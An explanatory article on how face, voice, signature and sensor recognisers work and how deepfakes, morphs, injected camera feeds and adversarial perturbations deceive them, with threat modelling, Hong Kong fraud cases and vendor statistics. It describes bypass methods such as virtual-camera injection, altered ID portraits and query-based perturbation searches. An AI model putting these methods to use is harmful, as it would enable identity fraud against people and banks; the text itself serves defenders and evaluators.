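# Deepfakes and adversarial examples against face, voice, handwriting and sensor recognition: attacks, tests and defences

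## How recognition systems decide and how they are deceived

A recognition system is a computer program that decides who a person is, whether a signature is genuine, or what a camera or another sensor has recorded. Phones use these systems to unlock for their owners, banks to check a customer's face or voice, border gates to compare a traveller with their passport photograph, and cars to read road signs. Each system contains a *recogniser*, a model that matches a person to an identity or labels an image, a sound or a sensor reading. Nearly all recognisers today are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on many examples.

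Attackers deceive recognition systems in two main ways. They use a generative model to forge a real person's face, voice or handwriting (a *deepfake*), or they alter an input so that the network computes the wrong answer (an *adversarial example*). The two need different defences because of how a recogniser turns an input into a decision.

### One login, from camera to decision

Suppose Ana opened a bank account last year and the bank's app photographed her face. This step is called enrolment. Today she opens the app, claims to be Ana and holds the phone in front of her face.

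The camera captures a few frames, and software checks whether they contain a face and whether it is sharp and properly lit. If not, the app asks for another try. A system without this check never fails to capture anyone, but poor photographs later cause rightful users to fail the comparison, according to *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a set of teaching slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson. The slides come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs the best-known tests of face recognition.

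The system next runs a liveness check, or *presentation attack detection* (PAD), to test whether the camera faces a live person and not a photograph, a screen or a mask. Some systems use the camera frames alone. Others ask the user to blink or turn their head, or use extra hardware such as an infrared light.

The matcher then finds the face, locates a few landmarks on it and uses them to rotate and scale the picture into a standard position. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites an experiment in which this alignment raised a model's accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of its errors. A neural network then converts the aligned face into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a critique of facial recognition, describes a modern system that reduces a scene of about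 2 million pixel values to an aligned face of 12,544 pixels, then to 512 numbers, and finally to a single score.

Training has arranged these numbers so that embeddings lie close together for photographs of the same person and far apart for photographs of different people. The bank stored such a list for Ana at enrolment. Engineers also call this list a template, and it has no standard format.

The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, which looks at the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

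cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides out their lengths, so the highest possible value is 1. If embeddings had two numbers instead of 512, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) would have a similarity of 0.

The last step compares the result with a threshold. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) writes the decision as "accept if *d*(*F*(*x*), *t*) < τ", where *x* is the new photograph, *F* the network, *t* the stored template, *d* a distance (small when the similarity is large) and τ the threshold. If the inequality holds, the system lets Ana in.

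### Moving the threshold

A face recognition system needs a threshold because two photographs of one person never give identical embeddings. Light, pose, age and the camera all change the numbers, so someone has to decide how much difference to tolerate.

In ten invented comparisons, both photographs show the same person, and the similarity scores are 0.81, 0.77, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.61, 0.58, 0.52, 0.44 and 0.33. In ten more, the photographs show different people, and the scores are 0.47, 0.36, 0.31, 0.24, 0.19, 0.15, 0.11, 0.06, 0.02 and −0.05. The two groups overlap slightly, so no threshold separates them perfectly.

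| Threshold | Different people accepted, of 10 | Same person rejected, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 4 |

The *false match rate* (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the matcher accepts. At a threshold of 0.30 it is 3 in 10. The *false non-match rate* (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that the matcher rejects. Real systems work with far lower rates. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set rules for logging in to US government services, require an FMR of at most 1 in 10,000 and recommend an FNMR below 5%. The FNMR target is deliberately looser because a rightful user who is rejected can try again or log in some other way.

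The *equal error rate* (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent. In the table, both rates are 10% at a threshold of 0.40, so the EER is 10%. The EER is useful for comparing two models in a laboratory. It is a poor guide to a working system, because an operator has to fix the threshold before the attacks arrive and the two kinds of error are rarely equally serious. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), the report on a public contest in detecting synthetic speech, dropped it as the main measure.

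A similarity score is not a probability, and scores from different matchers are not comparable. Grother and colleagues ran two photographs of John Lennon from different years through four algorithms. A 2022 algorithm gave a score of 0.383, which was a strong match because photographs of two different people score that high with it less than once in two million comparisons. A 2014 algorithm gave 0.562 but failed to match him. A buyer therefore can't interpret a vendor's promise of "a 90% match" without knowing the false match rate (FMR) at that score.

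Very low rates are also hard to measure. Common test sets contain too few pairs of different people to show an error that occurs once in a million comparisons. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing photographs of 4,096 people, one per person, across all of the roughly 8.4 million possible pairs. The threshold for an FMR of one in a million is then the one at which about eight pairs still pass. The estimate depends on those eight pairs, and on whether lookalikes are as common in the sample as in the population that will use the system.

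### Verification, identification and labelling a scene

Ana's login is a case of *verification*, in which the system compares one sample with one claimed identity. In *identification*, there is no claimed identity, so the system compares the sample with everyone in a database and returns the closest candidates, if any pass the threshold. The expected number of false matches grows with the size of the database. At an FMR of one in a million, a search through 12 million faces should wrongly match about a dozen strangers, if each comparison carries the same risk. Relatives increase the risk of a false match. Grother and colleagues describe a search in a gallery of 12 million mugshots that also held a photograph of one of the presenters. When they searched with a picture of her sister, ten algorithms ranked the presenter first, though with a weak score.

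To label a scene, such as a road sign seen by a car's camera, a network scores each label on a fixed list and picks the one with the highest score. It does not compare the image with an enrolled person's template, so there is no false match rate. The network can pick the wrong label or miss an object, and an attacker can try to cause either error without imitating anyone. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes an experiment in which black and white stickers on a road sign misled a sign classifier.

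### Imitating the person or exploiting the model

A deepfake is a face, voice or handwriting sample that someone has made or altered with a generative model to pass as a real person's. If the imitation is good, its embedding is close to that person's template for the same reason that the embedding of a new photograph of them would be.

Generative models are neural networks that produce new samples resembling their training data. A diffusion model, for instance, learns to remove noise from images in small steps, so it can start from pure noise and produce a new image. Extra inputs steer the result. In a face swap, one photograph supplies the identity and another the pose, expression and background. Other models animate a still face or speak any text in a given voice, and Wang and colleagues note that a few seconds of speech are now enough to clone a victim's voice. Researchers also use recognisers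 to evaluate generated fakes. *DiffSwap++* (2025), which presents a face-swapping method, grades its swaps partly by whether a recogniser retrieves the intended person from them, so improving on this measure means getting better at deceiving recognisers.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. It exploits the arithmetic inside the network. An embedding depends on thousands of pixel values, so many tiny changes, each chosen to push it in the same direction, can add up to a large shift. In a *white-box attack* the attacker knows the model completely and can calculate the changes. In a *black-box attack* the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing, and may work out the changes on a substitute model, since they often carry over. The altered input need not look or sound like whatever the model mistakes it for.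 NIST cites printed eyeglass frames that made face recognisers miss the wearer or take them for someone else, and a sound recording, almost unchanged to the ear, that a speech recogniser transcribed as any text the attacker chose.

A rough way to tell deepfakes from adversarial examples is to imagine a human guard who knows Ana. The guard would mistake a good deepfake of Ana for her, but would see that a man in printed glasses is someone else. A second, unrelated matcher would probably accept the deepfake too, while the glasses might fail there. This second test is less reliable because some adversarial examples also fool models they weren't designed for.

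Buyers need different defences against adversarial examples and deepfakes. Engineers can harden a matcher against adversarial examples, at least partly, because accepting them is a mistake in its computation. But a matcher is designed to accept samples that closely resemble an enrolled person, so detecting a deepfake requires other evidence: where the sample came from, or traces that the generator left in it.

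People can use either method to *impersonate* someone else or to *evade* recognition. Evasion is not always hostile. For example, *AuraMask* (2026) describes filters that people can apply to photographs of themselves before posting them, so that matchers no longer link the pictures to them.

Published work does not separate these terms so neatly. NIST's taxonomy groups deepfakes and masks with adversarial examples as "evasion attacks". Its main real-world case is the identity service ID.me, which found more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of other people. Kilany and Mahfouz separate physical spoofs, adversarial perturbations and generative manipulation, but list eyeglasses with the physical spoofs. Wang and colleagues call cloned speech "spoofed" when it is meant to fool a speaker verification system and "deepfake"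 when it forges a voice without that aim. Two papers that report success against "spoofing" may therefore have tested quite different kinds of attack.

### Where the fake enters

Part of the confusion comes from mixing up what a fake is with how it enters a recognition system, which can happen in two ways.

In a *presentation attack*, someone shows or plays a fake to the real sensor, for example by wearing a mask, holding a printed photograph or a tablet up to the camera, or playing audio through a loudspeaker next to the microphone. In an *injection attack*, someone inserts fake data after the sensor, so the real camera or microphone never records it. NIST's *Glossary* gives a forged video of a user and a morphed image as examples of injected data. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, a NIST test of liveness checks, worry most about personal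 devices because the receiving software cannot readily distinguish a virtual camera (a program that imitates a camera) from a physical one.

Any kind of content can take either route.

| | Presented to the sensor | Injected after the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine recording | A saved voice message, played through a loudspeaker | The same message, fed to the app as if it came from the microphone |
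| Deepfake | A face swap on a tablet in front of the camera | A face swap sent through a virtual camera |
| Adversarial example | Printed eyeglass frames on a real face | An image file with altered pixel values |

PAD looks for signs of an artefact in front of the lens, such as the edge of a tablet or print, or the hands holding it. When Ngan and colleagues cropped these signs out of their test images, error rates rose for every algorithm they tested. An injected video has no artefact and so shows none of these signs. Checking that data came unaltered from the real sensor is therefore a separate job, called *injection attack detection* (IAD), and much of it concerns the device and the connection rather than the picture.

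### Three cases that strain the definitions

A thief records Ana saying her passphrase and plays the recording to the bank. No generative model took part and nobody altered the sound, so this is neither a deepfake nor an adversarial example. The matcher even gets the right answer, since the voice is Ana's. What it cannot establish is that Ana is speaking now. (In network security a "replay attack" means something else, the re-sending of captured login messages, and NIST's glossary uses the term in that sense.)

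If the thief clones Ana's voice and adds carefully computed noise to the clone, the result is both a deepfake and an adversarial example. The clone supplies the likeness, and the noise can target the speaker matcher, the synthetic speech detector, or both. Wang and colleagues included adversarial attacks in their contest for the first time, as seven of the 16 attacks in the final evaluation, and found that detection got worse under them. Testing a detector only on clones without this noise doesn't show that it can handle the combined attack.

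A *face morph* blends photographs of two people into one picture that resembles both. Suppose two strangers have embeddings with a similarity of 0. An embedding exactly halfway between them would have a similarity of about 0.71 (the square root of one half) with each. With a threshold of 0.50, both people would pass as the person in the picture, although neither would pass as the other. Real morphs fall short of 0.71, but they can lose about 0.2 and still pass. A morph made by a generative model is loosely a deepfake, because it passes as a photograph of a real person, but ordinary blending software can also make morphs. A morph is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, because it resembles the people it matches.

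A morph differs from other attacks in when it does its damage. If it gets into a passport, the forgery becomes the stored reference. The person at the border gate is then live and undisguised, and the camera has not been tampered with, so a liveness check has nothing to detect.

### Why a low false match rate is no protection against forgery

The liveness check also makes two kinds of error. The *attack presentation classification error rate* (APCER) is the share of presentation attacks that a PAD system accepts as genuine. The *bona fide presentation classification error rate* (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as attacks. The test by Ngan and colleagues contained 1,417 still images of people holding up a printed or displayed photograph, and 21,218 genuine images. A detector that accepted 14 of the attack images would have an APCER of about 1%, and if it rejected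 212 of the genuine images, its BPCER would also be about 1%. As in matching, moving the decision threshold to lower one rate raises the other.

Each APCER covers only one type of attack. With the BPCER held at 1%, four of the 2023 algorithms missed none of the photograph attacks, but on another type, which NIST did not disclose, the best algorithm missed 13%.

Testers compute the FMR from pairs of different people who make no attempt to resemble each other, known as zero-effort impostors. *Casting the Net!* points out that if the test data represent the population well, an attacker who submits an arbitrary face succeeds at a rate equal to the FMR. A forger submits a face made to resemble the target's, so the FMR does not measure how often forgeries succeed. In the invented scores above, no stranger scored higher than 0.47, but a deepfake of Ana might score 0.72 and would pass at every threshold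 in the table. To stop it, the bank would have to raise the threshold to about 0.75, and would then reject eight of the ten genuine users.

*FaceSwapGuard* (2025) made 1,000 face-swapped images and submitted them to commercial face verification services. Every service matched more than 90% of the images to the person whose face had been swapped in, a figure the paper confusingly calls an FMR. Studies reviewed in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) found that printed photographs and replayed videos also succeeded more than 90% of the time, with few exceptions. The notable exception was an algorithm that also rejected many genuine users. More accurate matchers seem to be easier to fool with a good likeness, probably because their tolerance for a bad camera or a new haircut extends to the flaws of a print.

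A stricter threshold can stop some forgeries. The same review mentions face recognition systems that accepted three-dimensional masks at their normal settings but rejected them once the threshold was tightened to a false acceptance rate of 0.01%. Those masks were presumably not very good likenesses. Better forgeries still get through, and generators keep improving.

Matchers have also improved, but at recognising genuine pairs rather than at resisting forgeries. At an FMR of one in a million, one developer's algorithms rejected 28% of genuine pairs in 2017 and under 0.2% in 2023, according to Grother and colleagues. NIST's login rules state that the FMR does not account for active impersonation, and they require PAD wherever a face serves as a login factor. A data sheet that gives only the FMR therefore doesn't show how often a matcher accepts forgeries, which researchers have to measure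 separately. *Face Deepfakes* (2025), a review that includes such a test, sets the threshold using comparisons between ordinary people and then reports the share of deepfakes that score above it. *Breaking High Confidence* does the same with forged faces at the one-in-a-million threshold.

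## Deciding which attacks to defend against

Researchers have published far more attacks on recognition systems than any operator could test, and many need something a real attacker is unlikely to have, such as a complete copy of the model. Security engineers narrow the list with a *threat model*, a short written statement of what an attacker wants and can do. They then look for evidence that each remaining attack works outside a laboratory.

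### Writing a threat model

For a recogniser, the statement should cover five things:

- The attacker's goal. A fraudster wants to pass as someone else, while a person on a watchlist wants to avoid recognition. A saboteur may want a car to misread a road sign, which involves nobody's identity.
- Their knowledge of the model. They may have the model itself, only its scores, or only a yes or no.
- Their samples of the victim. Photographs of a face are often easy to find online. Clean recordings of a voice are usually harder to get, and genuine signatures harder still.
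- Their access to the sensor and the data path. A traveller at a staffed border gate can't touch the camera's cable. With a phone app, the attacker owns the camera, the operating system and the connection.
- The number of attempts they can make, including attempts under other names and at other companies.

The operator should add what one success would cost, because that decides how much testing is worth paying for.

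### Example: opening a bank account by phone

Suppose a bank lets new customers open accounts from home. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) describes the usual steps. The app photographs an identity document, reads its contactless chip if there is one, and takes a selfie to compare with the portrait on the document. A new applicant therefore supplies both the selfie and the portrait, whereas when Ana logged in to her existing account, the bank compared her face with a template it had stored.

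The fraudster wants an account in someone else's name, either to borrow money and disappear or to move stolen money through it. To get past the face comparison, the fraudster can either leave the victim's card unaltered and submit a selfie that looks like the victim, or alter the portrait on the card and submit a genuine selfie. A bank that plans only for fake selfies will miss altered cards. Some applicants also want to avoid being recognised. If the bank compares each new selfie with those of earlier applicants, a fraudster who has already opened nine accounts needs to look like a different person to open a tenth.

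A fraudster probably doesn't have a copy of the bank's matcher, but can practise on a freely available one, since adversarial changes that work against one matcher often work against others. If the matcher runs inside the app, the bank has to assume that attackers can study it, because anyone can download the app.

Lost and stolen cards provide a portrait, a name and a number, but attackers can buy better material cheaply. Persona's *2026 H1 selfie fraud report* (2026), from a company that sells identity checks, mentions criminal marketplaces that offered a person's details, documents and video selfies as a package for $12. A buyer of such a package does not need a deepfake, so a detector that looks for generated images would find none.

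The number of attempts matters more than it may seem. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1%, three attempts give a 3% chance of success and 90 attempts give about 60%. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a fake that fails once will often fail again at the same bank. Attempts with different cards at different lenders are closer to independent, and a limit on retries at one bank does not stop them.

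The bank can now write its threat model in a few lines. The attacker has someone's genuine lost identity card, photographs and perhaps a video of its owner, and full control of the phone. They don't have the matcher and learn only whether an application passed, but they can make dozens of applications under several names. The bank should also list the attackers it has left out, such as an employee who can approve applications by hand.

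### Five grades of evidence

Even this short statement covers replayed videos, face swaps, masks, altered cards and adversarial make-up. The bank can rank these attacks by grading the evidence for each.

1. *Digital laboratory result.* Researchers alter a file and feed it straight to a model, usually with full access to that model. A success proves that the weakness exists.
2. *Physical laboratory result.* Researchers print, wear or play the attack, and it still works through a real camera or microphone, despite changes in light, angle or background noise.
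3. *Test on a commercial product.* Researchers attack something that companies buy, without seeing the model inside. The face swaps that *FaceSwapGuard* submitted to commercial verification services belong here. Such a test may cover only the matcher, without the liveness and device checks that a bank would add.
4. *Test on a deployed service.* Researchers go through the same steps as a customer. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) took this approach with the age checks on adult websites, where 10 of 15 providers offered to estimate age from a selfie. The researchers showed images and videos to a phone's camera on a second screen. They also supplied them as camera input, once on an emulated phone and once on a real phone whose built-in restrictions they had removed.
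5. *Recorded crime.* Police, a court or a regulator reports that criminals used the attack and that a recogniser accepted it.

These grades measure how sure one can be that an attack works in practice, not how much harm it could do. A lack of recorded crimes is also weak evidence that an attack isn't being used, because a bank fooled by a deepfake thinks it has a real new customer and has nothing to report until money goes missing.

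### Criminals who deceived a recogniser

Some of the best-documented cases are from Hong Kong. The details come from what police and officials said about arrests, so they remain allegations until a court rules on them.

In 2023 Hong Kong police arrested six people who had applied for loans online with eight stolen identity cards. The lenders asked for a live selfie, and according to the South China Morning Post the group used a face-changing program to imitate the people on the cards. The group also submitted false proofs of address and income. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program* reports that the group sent up to 90 applications to 20 banks and finance companies, and that four applications succeeded.

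Most of those applications apparently did not involve a face swap. Fox News reported that at least 20 used AI and that one of these was approved, for a loan of about $8,900. That leaves three loans from roughly 70 other applications, so the face swaps brought no visible advantage. The numbers are too small to prove much, and a lender may have refused an application because of the false papers rather than the face. Press reports also disagree on how many bank accounts the group opened (54 in The Standard, 20 in Fox News).

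According to a Hong Kong government reply from June 2026, a later group used deepfake technology to replace the portraits on identity cards that people had reported lost, and passed the face recognition checks of online banks. The group opened 19 accounts and applied for loans and credit cards involving about HK$220,000 (roughly US$28,000). Police arrested 23 people in an operation launched in October 2025.

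According to the South China Morning Post's report on 22 arrests, probably from the same operation, the group blended its members' facial features with those of the cardholders and then uploaded the altered cards with selfies. The selfie could therefore be a genuine picture of a live person in front of a real camera, so a liveness check would have found nothing wrong, as with the morphed passport photograph described earlier. Police suspected this group of laundering more than HK$190 million. If the two reports describe one operation, the bank accounts were worth far more for moving stolen money than for obtaining loans.

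*8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring* (South China Morning Post, 2025) describes the same method. Francis Fong, of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation, told the newspaper that the banks "have no way to verify all Hongkongers' faces". To solve that problem, a bank needs a portrait that the applicant could not have altered, rather than a more accurate matcher. The portrait could come from a government database or from a chip whose contents the issuer has signed.

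In August 2025 Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA (2025), said it was strengthening banks' defences against deepfakes, especially those aimed at identity verification. Criminals can also buy fake identity documents. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, lists OnlyFake, an underground site that sold photorealistic fake passports.

### Criminals who deceived a person

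The most famous deepfake fraud involved no recogniser. According to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024), an employee in Hong Kong joined video calls with people who seemed to be senior officers of the company. The company lost some HK$200 million in 15 transfers before police received a report, about 900 times the sum in the government's account of the altered cards.

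The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year* reports the security chief's account of another case, in which a fraudster posing as a chief financial officer spent nearly 30 minutes on a video call and obtained almost HK$4 million. Police believed the fraudster had altered public videos beforehand and played them during the meeting. Because no software was checking who was on these calls, a better face matcher would not have prevented the losses, but requiring staff to confirm large transfers by calling a known number might have.

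Official statistics mostly mix the two kinds of crime. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3 (2026), received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that it labelled "AI related", with losses of $893 million. The label means only that the complaint mentions artificial intelligence, so a complaint about a worthless fund that advertised "AI trading" would qualify even if nobody had faked a face or a voice.

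Investment fraud makes up $632 million of the losses, or about 71%. Fraudulent payment requests to businesses, which include emails written with chatbots as well as cloned voices, account for another $30 million. Calls in which a relative seems to be in distress, sometimes with a cloned voice, cost victims over $5 million. In all three types of fraud, the criminal has to convince a person.

Identity theft is probably the category closest to a deceived recogniser, with 460 complaints and losses of $1.6 million, less than 0.2% of total losses. Even in these cases, the criminal may have used someone's details without passing any face or voice check. The breakdown by type of crime is incomplete, since its entries add up to only about 13,500 complaints.

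The FBI's count could be too low as well as too broad. IC3 points out that all investment fraud together cost more than $8 billion and that many victims don't realise AI was involved. A bank that loses money to a face swap may not know how the applicant passed, and may report the loss elsewhere or not at all. The figures are good evidence that criminals use AI to persuade people, but a bank can't use them to estimate how often criminals get past a recogniser.

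*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* cites the FBI's total for AI-related losses and an estimate of $27 billion for all US identity fraud in 2024 as part of the financial impact of attacks on identity documents. Neither figure is limited to losses from forged documents.

### Why vendors' growth figures are weak evidence

Much more dramatic numbers appear in the trade press. The summary of an opinion piece by Thompson (2026), *The surge in AI-driven fraud requires coordinated global defense*, refers to an "8,000% fraud surge". An 8,000% increase multiplies the starting figure by 81, so it could mean a rise from 10 cases to 810 or from 10,000 to 810,000. A bank would respond to these very differently.

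An invented example shows how such a figure can arise without any change in criminals' behaviour. A company checks 10 million selfies one year and flags 1,000 as deepfakes. The next year, with more customers, it checks 40 million and flags 8,000. It can truthfully announce growth of 700%, but the share of selfies flagged has only doubled, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. If the company also improved its detector, so that it now catches 80% of deepfakes instead of 40%, the true rate of attack is unchanged.

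Persona's report is more useful than most because it explains its counting method. The company examined about 27 million selfie checks from early 2026 that had failed for a fraud-related reason, and sorted them by how the image arrived and what it contained.

| | No AI content found | AI content found |
|---|---|---|
| Presented to the camera | 17.9 million (66.2%) | 5.4 million (20%) |
| Injected | 2.8 million (10.3%) | 952,000 (3.5%) |

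By this count, about three quarters of the failed checks involved no deepfake or other generated image. Virtual cameras accounted for 82% of the injections, and most of the injected material showed real people. This matches the threat model above, in which the fraudster buys a real person's video.

The data has serious limits, several of which Persona states. It treats every failed check as fraud, but each customer sets its own threshold, so the same selfie could fail at one company and pass at another. It also counts every attempt, and some fraud rings use bots to launch hundreds of thousands, so a few groups could skew the totals. The report doesn't state how many selfies Persona checked in total, so readers can't convert the 27 million into a rate.

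Companies can count only the attacks they catch, so Persona's table includes none of the attacks that succeeded. Persona also uses its own models to decide which selfies contain AI content. If a good face swap gets past the deepfake detector but fails because of the virtual camera, Persona counts it as having no AI content. Deepfakes could therefore make up more than a quarter of the failed checks, and an even larger share of the successful attacks.

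Commercial interest affects which numbers reach the public. *Unico responds to 'DIY Deepfakes,' fraud spike with authentication orchestration* (Burt, 2026) reports that the identity company Unico launched a product as attacks surged. *Deepfakes are overwhelming businesses unprepared to deal with AI threat* (McConvey, 2026) reports a finding from Pindrop, which sells protection against voice fraud, that 93% of business leaders fear they are unprepared. That figure measures worry, which Pindrop's own publicity may have helped to create. Persona's finding that most attacks are crude is more credible because it goes against the trend of deepfake headlines, though it also suits Persona, which sells checks on devices and behaviour as well as on faces.

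Forecasts can help a bank decide what to watch for, but they deserve similar caution because they are not records of attacks. In early 2025 Persona cited a Deloitte prediction, reported in Biometric Update's *Potential for deepfake audio, video to warp reality*, that fraud could cost financial firms and their customers as much as $40 billion by 2027. This is about 45 times the AI-related losses the FBI reported for 2025, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) expects better face swaps and larger-scale injection attacks over the following 12 to 15 months.

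### Common names for selfie fraud

Deciding which attacks to defend against is hard partly because companies use the word "deepfake" for different things. Singal (2026), in *Beyond 'deepfake'*, describes an attempt to agree on shared terms for selfie fraud, the Digital Taxonomy of Fraud, which Persona and University at Buffalo researchers launched in September 2026.

The idea is sensible because a bank could compare two companies' reports if both separated a replayed video from a face swap, and a virtual camera from a tablet held up to the lens. But Persona sells selfie checks and has an interest in how the industry divides the problem. A vendor will naturally think in the categories its own detectors produce, and buyers may then write those categories into their requirements. A taxonomy of selfie fraud could also draw attention away from cases like the altered Hong Kong cards, where the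 selfie may have been the only genuine part of the application. Before relying on the categories, buyers should check whether other vendors and independent laboratories adopt them.

FS-ISAC, a body through which financial firms share information about threats, has published an alternative with a wider scope. Its *Deepfakes in the Financial Sector* has nine classes in two domains. It also considers false information that moves markets and job applicants who hide their identity behind a deepfake, so it covers attacks that deceive people as well as machines. Whichever names the industry adopts, companies will still have to agree on whether to count attempts, attackers or successful frauds.

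### Placing eight attacks on the scale

The table gives each attack the highest grade that the evidence described so far supports. These grades are minimums, since one good test on a product or live service would raise several of them.

| Attack on a recogniser | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of a genuine recording | Physical laboratory | Prints and replayed videos fooled most face matchers in published studies. Persona's millions are failed attempts. |
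| Voice cloning | Digital laboratory | Wang and colleagues tested detectors on audio files. In the FBI's cases the cloned voice deceived people. |
| Face swap by injection | Recorded crime | A face swap helped to obtain one loan in the 2023 Hong Kong case, though the group could have shown it on a screen instead of injecting it. |
| Mask | Physical laboratory | Some face recognition systems accepted three-dimensional masks. ID.me reported attempts. |
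| Morph | Recorded crime | Blended portraits on lost cards passed Hong Kong banks' checks. This is not evidence about passport gates. |
| Adversarial accessory | Physical laboratory | Printed eyeglass frames misled face recognisers in experiments. |
| Forged signature | Digital laboratory, provisionally | Forgery on paper is an old crime, but a clerk's mistake is no evidence about software. |
| Altered road sign | Physical laboratory | Stickers misled a sign classifier in an experiment. |

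An attack can have a low grade because it is difficult, because nobody profits from it, or because nobody would notice it. Altered road signs offer a fraudster little money, so a lack of criminal cases would be almost no evidence that they don't work. A carmaker should test its cars against them because one misread sign could kill someone. Cloned voices are cheap and fraudsters already use them on people, so a bank with a voice login should test it against them without waiting for a reported case.

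For remote account opening, the bank in the example should defend against the altered card first, because criminals have already used it successfully and neither a better matcher nor a liveness check would stop it. Genuine videos, whether injected or shown on a screen, should come next because they need little skill and appear to be the most common attack material. The bank should test face swaps at the same time, since they can be injected or shown on a screen too. Masks cost more to make for each victim, so they can wait a little. Adversarial glasses can come last, because a fraudster who can put their own features on the card has little reason to wear them.

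## Testing a recogniser against adversarial examples

Adversarial examples deserve their own test, even though adversarial glasses came last on the bank's list because its fraudster has easier ways to get past its checks. An attacker who can inject image files doesn't have to wear anything, and an altered identity card doesn't help someone who wants to avoid recognition. Researchers have also broken many published defences that had looked sound. The arithmetic below also applies to speech, signatures and road signs, but the physical tests in this section involve faces and palms.

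### Why small changes work

Suppose a recogniser computes its score by multiplying each input value by a fixed weight and adding up the products. An attacker may change every value by at most *e*. The most damaging choice is to raise the values with positive weights and lower those with negative weights, so that every change pushes the score the same way. The score then moves by

*e* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

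With 10,000 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and *e* = 0.01, the score shifts by 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1. If black is 0 and white is 1, a change of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, which is hard to see. With only 100 inputs, the same attack would shift the score by 0.01.

Random noise of the same strength has much less effect. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and each change is equally likely to be up or down, most of the changes cancel out and the typical shift is about 0.01, a hundredth of the attacker's. A matcher can therefore work well with a grainy camera and still fail on an adversarial image that looks no grainier.

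Neural networks often behave almost linearly over small changes to their input, even though they are nonlinear, and this is one explanation for adversarial examples. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, trace this explanation to an early paper that blamed "excessive linearity".

For a matcher that compares embeddings, the attacker starts from a photograph *x* and looks for a change *δ* that solves this problem:

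maximise cos(*F*(*x* + *δ*), *t*), with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every value *i*

Here *F* is the network and *t* is the template of the person the attacker wants to impersonate. To evade recognition, the attacker uses their own template as *t* and minimises the similarity instead. Either attack succeeds once the score crosses the matcher's threshold.

The limit *ε* is called the attacker's *budget*, and researchers usually write it as a number of brightness steps out of 255, such as 8/255. Some instead limit the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For a printed patch, they limit the area and allow any change inside it. Without some limit, the attack would be trivial because the attacker could replace the whole picture with a photograph of the victim.

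### How attackers find the change

In a white-box attack, the attacker calculates the *gradient*, a list that shows how the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. The gradient has the same role as the weights in the linear example, but it varies from image to image. The attacker uses it to change the image slightly, brings any pixel that has moved beyond the budget back within it, then recalculates the gradient and repeats. This method, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), is also testers' standard tool.

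An attack prepared on a substitute model *transfers* to another model most readily when the two models' gradients point in similar directions. How often this happens depends heavily on the test. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prepared changes on one ordinary image classifier and tried them on three others. The best of seven methods fooled the other classifiers 71.9% of the time on average with a budget of 16/255, and 14.3% with 4/255. When the attack had to produce one particular wrong label, the rates fell to 11.7% and 0.3%.

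The choice of substitute mattered just as much. Plain PGD at 16/255 transferred only 6.2% of the time from the ordinary classifier, but 78.5% of the time from one hardened against attack. A vendor who reports that "transfer attacks failed" may have picked a poor substitute. A successful transfer can also mislead, because a change of 16/255 can damage a picture enough to confuse any model.

If the recogniser returns its similarity score, an attacker needs neither the gradient nor a good substitute model. They can submit images repeatedly and keep the changes that move the score in the direction they want. Kaznacheev and colleagues designed a forehead patch this way with roughly 10,000 to 20,000 queries to a research model. A limit of 20 queries a minute, which they cite for one free commercial service, would slow such an attack but not prevent it, because 10,000 queries would take a little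 over eight hours.

Some attacks need far fewer queries. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) created new faces that a matcher took for the target, although they looked unlike the target and often had another apparent gender. Without queries, 22% to 63% of these faces passed Amazon's face comparison service at its default threshold of 0.8, and 1% to 7% passed at 0.99. With 100 score queries per target, 92% to 99% passed at 0.8 and 9% to 41% at 0.99. The attack fixes its queries in advance, so a monitor that looks for long runs of almost identical images would probably miss it. The researchers also put such faces on their own profiles at several dating apps, took the live face check with their own faces and received verification badges.

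Kim and colleagues suggest returning only "accept" or "reject", but worry that European rules on explaining automated decisions might require scores. A bank could probably keep the scores in its records and explain a refusal without sending them to the app. A higher threshold also helped when the researchers trained a matcher for it from the start. The share of generated faces that matched fell from over 96% on two ordinary models to between 2.5% and 16%.

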